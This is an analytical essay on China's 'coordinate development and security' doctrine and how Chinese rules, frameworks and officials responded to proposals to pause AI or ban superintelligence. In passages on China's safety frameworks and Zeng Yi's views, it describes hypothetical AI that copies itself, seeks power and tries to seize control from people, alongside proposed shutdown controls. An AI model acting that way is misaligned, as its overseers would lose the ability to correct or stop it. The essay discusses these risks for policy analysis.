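# China's "coordinate development and security" doctrine and its response to proposals to pause AI

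## What "coordinate development and security" means

"Coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全) is a Chinese Communist Party formula meaning that a country should plan for growth and security together, and should not give up one to get more of the other. Party leaders have used it since 2014 and apply it to grain supplies, local government debt, foreign trade and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

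On AI, the formula contrasts with Western proposals to stop or slow the most advanced systems. These include an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and a call in September 2026 for a slowdown. Many Chinese documents on AI from these years never mention such proposals and instead set out their own approach, centered on this formula.

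### The words

The verb *tongchou* (统筹), "coordinate", combines the characters for uniting and planning. The Chinese scholar Shangguan, in *Historical Experience of the Communist Party of China*, explains it as unified planning and comprehensive consideration, a way to handle goals that do not automatically reinforce each other. *Fazhan* (发展), "development", covers technology as well as economic growth. *Anquan* (安全), rendered here as "security", is the hardest of the three words to translate.

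The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety", which usually means freedom from accidents, and "security", which means protection from people who intend harm, so a translator has to choose between them each time. The official English version of *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, translates *anquan* as "safety" in "food and drug safety" but as "security" in "food security", which concerns the supply of grain. It also translates the phrase 安全发展 as "safe development" in a passage on new technology and as "secure development" in one on the economy as a whole.

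In AI documents, the choice between "safety" and "security" can change what English readers think the text is about. "AI safety" suggests accidents and loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system), while "AI security" suggests hackers and spies. Erickson (2025), in *New White Paper*, posted a rough translation of the white paper on the day it came out. In that translation, China promises a system for supervising and evaluating AI "security". The guidance that China first issued in 2024 uses the same Chinese word, *anquan*, but its English title is AI Safety Governance Framework.

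*Anquan* also has a political meaning that "safety" lacks. The State Council Information Office ranks political security first among all kinds of security and defines its core as the socialist system and the Party's hold on power. A Chinese rule on AI *anquan* may therefore cover chatbots that criticise the Party as well as models that escape their operators' control. Counting every mention of "AI safety" in a translated document as a concern about loss of control will overstate how often the document raises that concern.

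The verb has no settled English translation either. In the white paper alone, the official translators render the same Chinese phrase as "coordination of", "balancing", "an integrated approach to" and "overall and balanced consideration", so a reader of the English could easily miss that it is a fixed slogan. China's AI documents and diplomacy often use a related wording, "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重).

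### From a security speech to the five-year plans

For about three decades the Party had a simpler rule. Deng Xiaoping said in 1992 that development was "the fixed principle", and officials acted on that principle, according to the introduction to the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought*, a translated Party essay. Xi Jinping changed the rule in stages.

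On 15 April 2014, Xi Jinping addressed the first meeting of a new Central National Security Commission and set out the holistic national security concept, the doctrine that security spans politics, the economy, technology and other fields under Party leadership. *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), the official text of the speech, lists eleven such fields. By the white paper of May 2025, the list had grown to twenty, including artificial intelligence. In the 2014 speech, Xi also gave the reasoning behind the formula, that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development. He used the fixed phrase later that year in a speech on foreign affairs, and repeated it at a meeting on national security on 17 February 2017. The official translation of the 2017 speech, *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), renders it as "coordinate development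 and security".

In October 2017 the Party's 19th congress wrote the holistic concept into its basic policy, according to Henan University's *A Holistic View of National Security*. Economic planners were slower to change their language. The 13th Five-Year Plan of 2016 still called development the "first priority", and for several years the new phrase appeared only in security documents or in the security chapters of general ones. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors, who draw on the analyst Howard Wang, suggest that this delay reflects the limits of Xi's power in his first term. They infer this from the timing of slogans, which bureaucratic inertia could also explain.

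The formula entered economic planning in October 2020, when the Central Committee made it part of the guiding thought for the 14th Five-Year Plan. The plan, published in 2021, gave it its own section. The white paper of May 2025 calls it "a major principle of governance". The Chinese text also repeats Deng's slogan that development is a hard truth and adds that security is a hard truth too. The official English version omits the allusion and says only that China attaches "paramount importance to both".

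On 23 October 2025, the *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* listed the formula, here translated as "ensuring both development and security", among six core principles for the 2026 to 2030 plan. The plan itself repeats the passage almost word for word in the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform.

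The plan's passages on AI follow the same pattern. They encourage work on "pathways towards general AI" and feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. The draft submitted to China's legislature in March 2026 mentioned AI 52 times, up from 11 in the previous plan, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility*. The draft called for faster breakthroughs in chips and foundation models, and for a risk management system covering AI's whole life cycle, with safety monitoring and emergency response.

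### The reasoning

In this doctrine, development supplies the means of security. Xi applied the idea to military power in 2014, saying that only a prosperous country can build a strong army and only a strong army can protect the country. The white paper extends this to a country's whole material and technological base, and concludes that "stagnation leads to insecurity". The Chinese text is blunter, and Erickson translates it as "lack of development is the greatest insecurity".

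Development, in turn, depends on security. War, unrest or a financial collapse would stop growth and could destroy what earlier growth had built. A government that neglects security to grow faster will later lose that growth, but stopping growth for the sake of security will also leave it less secure, so it should plan for both at once. Chen Wenqing, then head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, described this relationship in the *People's Daily* on 31 December 2020, in the essay that the Center for Strategic Translation published in English. He compared development and security to the two wheels of a cart and the two wings of a bird, and warned that a marked weakness in either would hold back the whole national project.

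This argument doesn't fully support the Party's conclusion. It shows that a country cannot go long without either development or security, but not that every trade between them is bad. A factory that shuts for a week to repair its boilers, for example, loses a week's output without abandoning production.

Shangguan concedes much of this. Shangguan thinks much Chinese research takes the unity of development and security for granted and pays too little attention to the opposition between them. Development brings change, competition and risk, while security needs stability and certainty. Shangguan separates the claim that the two should be balanced from the question of "whether they can be balanced".

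The official texts do not settle whether development or security comes first. Chen calls development the Party's top priority but also says that neither may be neglected. The white paper makes development the "primary task" and security the "top priority". The Center for Strategic Translation's editors think Chen avoids the contradiction by treating the two as parts of one whole. They also point out that this suited him because it gave the security agencies a say in economic planning.

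### How a pause differs

A pause is a temporary halt to training AI systems above some level of capability. A prohibition is a ban on building a kind of AI, such as superintelligence, until stated conditions are met. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast developers advance AI capabilities, without a halt.

All of these proposals involve deliberately giving up some development. A pause would give researchers time to work on safety while the systems they study stay roughly where they are. The speeches, plans and white paper described above are about how to govern a country and are not responses to any such proposal, so the contrast with a pause is an inference from their reasoning. By that reasoning, a pause looks unwise because a country that stops developing AI also stops building some of the means to protect itself.

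A supporter of a pause could still accept both of the Party's premises. An AI catastrophe would end development too, and losing a few months of progress might be a small sacrifice to protect everything that comes after. The disagreement is then about how likely the catastrophe is and how much the extra months would reduce the danger.

Suppose a developer finishes training a new model, and in a test for dangerous capabilities the model gives an untrained person usable instructions for making a pathogen. Engineers can fix most of the problem in two months with filters and further training, but fixing the rest would take another ten months.

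If a pause rule sets its limit at this level of capability, every developer under the rule has to stop training models above it, including developers whose models have passed the test. Research on understanding and controlling existing models continues. Training resumes when the pause expires or, if the rule includes a safety condition, when developers have met it.

The formula requires the developer and its regulators to deal with the failure while AI development as a whole continues. Releasing the model unchanged would neglect security, and stopping the whole field would neglect development. An official could defend almost any response between these as coordinating development and security. For example, the developer could release the model after two months with filters and train its successor in the meantime, hold the model back for the full year, or offer it only to vetted laboratories.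 An official could even defend cancelling this one model, because the white paper also calls for the country to define its security boundaries clearly and hold to them.

### No threshold and no rate of exchange

The case exposes the formula's main weakness as a guide to decisions, which is that it names both development and security but includes no rule for trading one against the other. To choose between two months and twelve, an official needs either a level of risk above which no model is released, whatever its benefits, or a measure of how much delay a given cut in risk is worth.

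The phrase can therefore justify tighter or looser rules. Chen Xiangyang, a senior researcher at a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, uses it to argue for tighter ones. He argues, according to the summary of his article in China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, that the new plan gives security a more explicit place to correct officials' old habit of putting development first. An official who wanted fewer rules could instead quote the white paper, which rejects "over-securitization" and the pursuit of absolute security, and treats stagnation as a danger in itself. Chen Xiangyang and Chen Wenqing both write from the security side of the state, so their emphasis is weak evidence of how an economic ministry would apply the phrase.

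Defenders of the formula can reply that this flexibility is intended. The State Council Information Office describes the aim as a "dynamic balance" and says that the scope of security "adjusts dynamically as the country develops". A fixed number would soon be out of date, especially for a fast-moving technology. Shangguan argues that how well a government balances development and security depends on how it reads its environment, what tasks it sets and which strategy it picks. In the 1960s the Party expected war, so it favoured security and from 1964 built up industry in a strategic rear area, a campaign known as the Third Front. From the late 1970s it had the same goals but weighted them very differently, putting growth at the centre because it expected peace.

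The reply answers the charge that the formula is empty, since officials who follow it must attend to both goals and revisit the balance between them. But that balance then depends on who judges the conditions, which under the holistic national security concept means the Party leadership. Shangguan's own history describes how, from the late 1950s, the Party misjudged the state of class struggle and, meaning to protect the regime, greatly widened its campaign against supposed rightists. It changed course two decades later. Such adjustment works if people notice a mistake in time and can still correct it, and many supporters of a pause doubt that either would be true if humans lost control of advanced AI.

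## 2023: the six-month pause letter and the Global AI Governance Initiative

### What the letter asked for

In 2023, Chinese scientists and executives responded to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated 22 March and released a week later. In it, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

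During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. Work to make existing systems safer and more accurate would continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it, so that the pause could apply above a set amount. Neither the letter nor the FAQ explained how one country would check laboratories in another.

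### Supporters and opponents in China

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who advises UNESCO on AI ethics, signed the letter. He explained why in *对话曾毅* ("A Conversation with Zeng Yi"), an interview published that May in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (沈, 2023). He said generative AI was moving so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to build large models while few people talked about how to prevent harm. He thought a six-month pause was necessary but not enough. Zeng did not believe the models of the day were truly intelligent, and described them as information processing that only looks intelligent, but he supported a pause because people were unprepared.

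Other signatories had narrower aims. Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, told the South China Morning Post that he disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped for a better way to coordinate large companies' work (*Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*). The state press was not uniformly hostile. China Daily published the opinion column *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) on 3 April, and the state-run Science and Technology Daily published Gong's commentary *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (2023) on 13 April.

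The best-known opponent was Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, which was building its own large language model. On 30 March, the day after the letter's release, he said Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early to worry about the risks. The Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) quotes him as saying that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also objected, arguing that civilization should be able to move forward.

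The same article also quotes science ministry officials promising strong support for AI. They spoke on 24 February, a month before the letter, so their remarks show existing policy and not a government response to the letter, although the article makes them look like part of the reply.

Zeng's Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, ran an online survey with his centre at the Academy in the week after the letter came out. The results are in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). By 4 April, 566 people had answered:

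| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause training above GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% |
| Pause all large-model research for six months | 5.65% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

Some people who expected a pause to fail might have welcomed one that worked, so not all of them were necessarily opponents. Far more respondents, 90.81%, wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for every large model used in public-facing services. Even among people working on large models, 81.43% agreed, while 45.71% opposed the pause. Some opponents argued, in terms close to the Party's formula, that China should respond to the challenges of large models but that this did not mean it should stop developing them.

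The sample was a self-selected group that knew a lot about AI, and one of the survey's authors had signed the letter, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the Chinese public thought. A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, reported a more careful survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Of these students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months and 43% opposed it. American polls from 2023 had found majorities of 51% to 61% for a pause, depending on the wording, but the comparison is loose because those polls covered adults in general. The Chinese students also had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made some of them cautious.

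### Is "not developing" the greatest insecurity?

Zhou's saying (in Chinese, 不发展是最大的不安全) closely matches a line in the government's national security white paper, but he applied it to AI two years before the white paper came out. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023) reports his argument that large models would start a new industrial revolution, raise productivity and so make countries more competitive. He said a country without them would fall behind, and that falling behind was the biggest security risk.

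This is a strong argument against pausing alone. If one country stops and its rivals do not, it alone is held back by the delay, and the world still faces any dangerous systems the rivals build. Americans made the same argument about China, with each side assuming that the other would continue. The Center for Data Innovation, an industry-backed group in Washington, warned against "hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage", according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, opposed the pause for the same reason.

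But the letter asked for a pause covering every leading developer. If all of them stop and can prove it, none falls behind the others. The Future of Life Institute added that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable, which challenges Zhou's premise that more capable AI makes its owner safer.

A country that is behind can still object that a mutual pause freezes the leader's advantage, but whether it does depends on where the limit is set. The letter's limit was GPT-4, and Zhou estimated that Chinese companies were two years from reaching it, so they could have kept training throughout the pause. If their pace held, six months would have closed about a quarter of the gap. Zhou seems to have seen this. Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI* reports that he also said a halt above GPT-4 would not affect China's progress. His saying is therefore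 a better argument against China slowing its own development than against the letter's proposal.

The objection is stronger against a rule that stops every developer at its current level, such as the halt to all large-model research that a few of Zeng's respondents wanted. It is also stronger against a long pause, because once followers reach the limit, the leader may still have more chips, customers and experience, and the pause would keep anyone from overtaking it with a better model.

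Verification matters more than either point. If one side can secretly break a pause, only the honest side will pause, and Zhou's argument applies in full. The letter required verification but did not say how to do it, so a Chinese official in 2023 could have accepted the case for a mutual pause and still doubted that both sides would observe this one.

### The generative AI rules

During this debate, China was writing its first binding rules for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, which DigiChina translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The regulator and six other agencies issued the final version on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an English text of the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management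 of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Neither the draft nor the final version mentions the pause letter.

The agencies relaxed the draft in many places:

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No stated exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no generative AI service to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
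| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any launch to the public | Only for services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
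| Users | Providers must check real identities and may not profile users | Neither clause remains |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases not covered by other laws | No separate fines, but regulators can suspend a service |

Article 3 of the final text also adds a principle that was not in the April draft. It commits the government to "placing equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重) and to combining innovation with governance by law. New articles encourage work on algorithms and chips, shared computing power and public training data.

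段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Beijing firm Han Kun, see the changes as an application of the formula. They write in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that the final version coordinates development and security better than the draft did. In *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng point to a more ordinary cause: companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, along with research institutes tied to the industry ministry, had commented on the draft. These accounts can both be true, since companies explained what they could not do (no developer can guarantee that data scraped from the internet is accurate), and the formula gave regulators a respectable reason to make concessions.

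They did not relax political control. Services must still uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. Regulators gained explicit power to have foreign services blocked. Sun and Zeng think the inspection clause became stricter in one respect, because providers may now have to hand over training data and algorithms instead of descriptions of them. Here *anquan* mostly means security against harmful information, and the rules set no limit on a model's capabilities.

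The July measures differ most sharply from the pause letter in their research exemption. The Future of Life Institute wanted to stop developers from training powerful models. Under the measures, a Chinese company could train a model of any size in its own laboratory, and the rules would apply only once it offered a service to the public.

### A stop button at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023, eight days after the agencies issued the measures, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. Zeng Yi, an invited speaker, warned that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term, and that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this warning. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence.

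China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked Zeng for his briefing but did not repeat the warning about extinction. In his speech (AGORA, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023), he mentioned data privacy, false information, inequality, jobs and misuse by terrorists. He said that whether AI turned out good or evil would depend partly on "how we balance development and security".

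Zhang did call for testing and evaluating AI systems over their whole life cycle, so that people have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He also wanted countries to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur, and told leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that may have serious negative consequences.

This is quite different from a pause, because a stop button is kept for a critical moment, and the letter's supporters thought that moment had already come. Zhang did not say who should press the stop button, on what evidence, or whether it should stop one system or a whole class of training runs. Still, a state that wants the ability to stop AI accepts that stopping could sometimes be right, which Zhou's saying, taken alone, does not allow for.

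Zhang was more specific about what China opposed, accusing "a certain developed country", plainly the United States, of building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology to keep its dominance.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting on China's overseas investment programme (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Ambassador Zhang then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General to circulate to all member states (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

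The Initiative asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", using the wording of the July measures in diplomacy. It calls for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, with different rules for different tiers and types of AI. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China's later AI Safety Governance Framework carries out these principles, but the Initiative itself sets no risk levels and does not specify what should happen to a model that fails a test.

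The Initiative's other main concern is access. China says every country, whatever its size or political system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting supply chains through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the obvious target is American export controls on advanced chips. China also calls for developing countries to have more say in global AI governance and for richer countries to help them close the gap. It supports UN discussions about setting up an international institution to govern AI, but doesn't propose a specific body or define its powers.

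The Initiative neither proposes nor mentions a pause. It also doesn't mention the March letter, so it is not evidence that Beijing considered the letter and rejected it. It does suggest a preference for letting development continue while using tests and tiered rules to control the risks. The clauses on access also suggest that China would most resist a pause drawn up by a group of rich countries and enforced by withholding chips, because it would conflict with nearly everything the Initiative says about equal rights and exclusive groups. A pause that all countries negotiated at the UN would be much harder to fault on those grounds. A country that took the words about human control seriously might even support such a pause for systems that nobody knew how to control.

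Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), senior Chinese AI figures made AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China by attending the summit and by signing a separate statement about extinction risk earlier that year. Carnegie adds that safety still ranked below economic growth.

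## 2024 to early 2026: the safety frameworks and the call to prohibit superintelligence

### Framework 1.0

On 9 September 2024 TC260, a Chinese committee that drafts cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The committee wrote this catalogue of risks and countermeasures to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework's principles begin with "equal emphasis on development and security". The next line is "Prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the one after that makes preventing safety risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". The principles do not establish whether innovation or safety takes precedence when the two conflict.

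TC260 separated risks inherent in the technology, such as biased data and opaque reasoning, from risks that arise when people use it. *Anquan* is as broad here as elsewhere, since the inherent risks include foreign countries cutting off supplies of chips and software. The last risk listed, under ethics, is losing control of a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. The countermeasures for ethical risks offer little protection against such an AI. They are filters against discrimination and, for AI in key sectors such as government, emergency controls.

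TC260 also proposed a register of AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", but gave no figure for the threshold. Developers would have to register these systems and protect them from design through to maintenance. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the proposal did not call for developers to stop training.

### Ding Xuexiang's brakes

The best-known official explanation of why safety helps development came from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Party's top leadership body. On 21 January 2025, after a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he answered a question about how AI could serve humanity. According to an official summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), he compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver "would not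 feel safe to step on the gas pedal" without knowing that the brake worked.

Ding's comparison bears on proposals to pause AI, though he was not replying to one. The Party's point is that good brakes let a driver go faster. Many supporters of a pause think AI developers are in the position of a driver who doubts the brakes and so should not set off at all. Ding would presumably answer with his next claim, that China already has "robust regulatory systems" and is confident that it can manage AI. That may be true of chatbots, but it's much harder to know whether it's true of systems more capable than people, because nobody has had one to test.

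He also warned that disorderly competition between countries could become a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and said China would not compete excessively. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, treats this as a sign of heightened concern. Senior officials rarely use the term for a specific risk, and when they used it about finance, the government also tended to act. Ding wanted the UN to write "strong and effective rules" and cited its record on nuclear safety and biosecurity. International law bans biological weapons outright, so his precedent leaves room for prohibitions, although he did not propose one for AI.

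### The 2025 Action Plan

Six months later, China released a plan for international cooperation at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), dated 26 July, presents AI as a "public good" that brings both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. The Chinese text, published by the news site Huanqiu, lists six principles, with "development-oriented" (发展导向) directly before "safe and controllable" (安全可控). The first three of its thirteen points are about seizing AI's opportunities, promoting innovation and spreading AI through industry. They encourage bold experiments and the removal of technical barriers.

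Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the Global Times that the plan rests on development, open cooperation and effective governance. He began with development, which he called 发展为要, roughly "development is what matters". None of the six principles concerns a pause, so readers can only infer the plan's position on one from what it emphasizes. The order of points is weak evidence of that position, since a plan meant to attract developing countries would naturally open with what they stand to gain.

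Some speakers at the conference were less optimistic. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At a meeting on the sidelines, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement calling for red lines.

### Framework 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre, released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and contributors included research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). In the state-run Science and Technology Daily, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) credits the drafting to "the Chinese government", which overstates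 the framework's authority. The framework is not legally binding, and in its announcement, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives in English, the regulator classes it as a "technical document" of the standards committee.

The drafters wrote in their preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in a year, citing models that reason better and small, capable models that anyone can download. They also added a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes two scholars on what the principle means. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology said it guards against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory thought the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology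 under human control.

Neither scholar said that safety now outranks innovation. In the regulator's announcement, a CNCERT/CC official said the new version "balances technological innovation with governance practices". Sheehan and Singer conclude that China still gives development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric.

Version 2.0 keeps the inherent and application risks of version 1.0 and adds secondary risks (衍生风险, also translated as "derivative"), meaning the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. These include falling demand for labour, strain on electricity and water supplies, emotional dependence on chatbots, and loss of control. Version 2.0 does not rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control.

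They then proposed grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

To prevent loss of control, the framework recommends building human control into critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep the final decision. It suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" to shut a system down quickly in "extreme situations". It also recommends that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data.

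### Graded control in place of a pause

Framework 2.0 offers a way to handle dangerous AI without a general halt to development, by tightening controls as the risk rises. In the earlier example of a model that can help an untrained person make a pathogen, the developer should exclude the most sensitive data while building the model and be able to roll back to an earlier version. Before deployment, engineers check the outside tools the model will use. Once it is running, they keep logs and watch for misuse, and in an extreme case they shut it down.

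A model's grade depends partly on its use, because two of the three factors are about application and scale. The same model might get a lower grade if only a few vetted laboratories run it than if it is in a public app with millions of users. This makes sense for most harms, but it could miss a model that becomes dangerous during training, before it has any users. The intelligence factor could cover this case, but only if someone grades unfinished models and treats high intelligence as dangerous in itself.

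Shutdown controls also work only if somebody still controls the system. Once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with a copy can run it, and the company cannot switch those copies off. For open models, the stage before release therefore matters far more than any later one. The drafters recognise that open models can spread flaws and help criminals train malicious ones, but their proposed remedy is to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call "unsatisfying".

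Graded control has an advantage over a pause if the danger is limited to particular models. A developer can fix or withhold one model without stopping work on safer ones, and regulators learn from systems in use. Graded control works less well if the first serious failure is irreversible.

### Could any grade make a developer stop?

Framework 2.0 is guidance, so its risk grades cannot legally force a developer to stop training or deploying a model. According to SESEC, the grades are meant to allow more targeted safety measures. A regulator could still respond to an "extremely serious" risk by keeping a system off the market.

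The drafters ask regulators in each sector to adapt the grades to their own fields. A health regulator and a transport regulator might therefore set different limits, and a general-purpose model still in training would belong to neither field. The rules in force around the same time give regulators more power over services than over research:

| Document | Status | Power to stop AI |
|---|---|---|
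| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Regulators can suspend a public service, but research without one is exempt |
| Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Guidance | Recommends shutdown controls for extreme situations |
| AI emergency response guidelines (September 2025) | Practice guidelines | List service suspension as one way to contain an incident |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (October 2025) | Binding | The new AI article adds no duties for developers |

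The emergency guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they do not cover loss of control. The same issue summarises an article in *Science* by Chinese legal and industry experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The experts say that exempting research and open-source releases helps innovation, but they want more caution about frontier models because misuse could bring "extreme risks".

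Sheehan and Singer think Chinese guidance can turn into rules faster than its American equivalents. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 circulated a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, had taken effect by the autumn of 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk. It issued a third version of the framework in September 2026. A mandatory stop at the top risk grade could be introduced in this way, but officials would have to see the danger as pressing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought such an event unlikely in the near term.

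### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after Framework 2.0 came out, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support.

They differ mainly in where they place the burden of proof. The prohibition bars developers from building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, whereas graded control lets them keep building more capable systems until someone identifies a risk serious enough to stop them. Ding's comparison, which makes a working brake a condition for acceleration, fits the prohibition surprisingly well. Its demand for public support fits less well with a doctrine that leaves such judgements to the Party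 leadership.

A prohibition on superintelligence would also hinder China less than a halt to all AI. Ding said that China develops AI mainly to change its economy and improve people's lives, and much of that needs only ordinary systems in factories, hospitals and offices. But the line between ordinary AI and superintelligence would be hard to draw. China's new five-year plan encourages work towards general AI, and research that makes ordinary models more useful may also bring superintelligence closer.

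### Zeng Yi and Yao Xu

In February 2026, Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries excerpts in English. In their introduction, the editors mention the call for a temporary "prohibition" on superintelligence but do not say whether the Chinese government supported it. In the excerpts, Zeng neither mentions the call nor asks for a ban. He says it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety than to seek quick success and risk irreversible harm.

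Zeng's main argument is that superintelligence would not be a tool like earlier technologies. It might have its own goals, and it could be so capable that a small mismatch with human values would lead to catastrophe. Zeng trusts repeated rounds of attacking, defending and evaluating a model to deal with privacy leaks and disinformation, but he does not think this solves the long-run problem. Developers now teach models human values largely by rewarding answers that people prefer, and he expects this to fail with superintelligence. He hopes instead that AI can develop its own empathy and moral intuition, though this is more an aspiration than a method.

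Zeng also says that developers should not lower safety guardrails just because they might reduce a model's capabilities. This is much closer to a decision rule than the Party's formula is, because it puts safety ahead of capabilities when the two conflict. He nevertheless appeals to the formula, praising China for "the coordination of development and safety" and for the Global AI Governance Initiative, and presents slowing down as a way to follow official policy.

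In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao Xu (2025), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, defends pursuing innovation and security together. He warns that risks could get out of control if innovation outpaces governance, and that bad governance could stifle innovation. Under his "two hands, both strong" approach, developers should consider security from the start of research, regulators should vary their oversight at deployment, and both should monitor systems in operation and prepare for emergencies. This closely resembles the approach of Framework 2.0.

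Yao's article appeared in September 2025, before the superintelligence statement, and discusses neither a pause nor superintelligence. The risks he names are bias, disinformation, privacy violations and threats to stability. Zeng would handle several of these in much the same way, so the two disagree less than their slogans suggest. The central question is whether governance can keep up with systems that might outthink the people governing them. Yao cites more than 100 large Chinese models, over 4,500 AI companies and nearly 249 million users of registered services. These figures show that an industry can grow under regulation, but not that the same regulation would contain a superintelligence.

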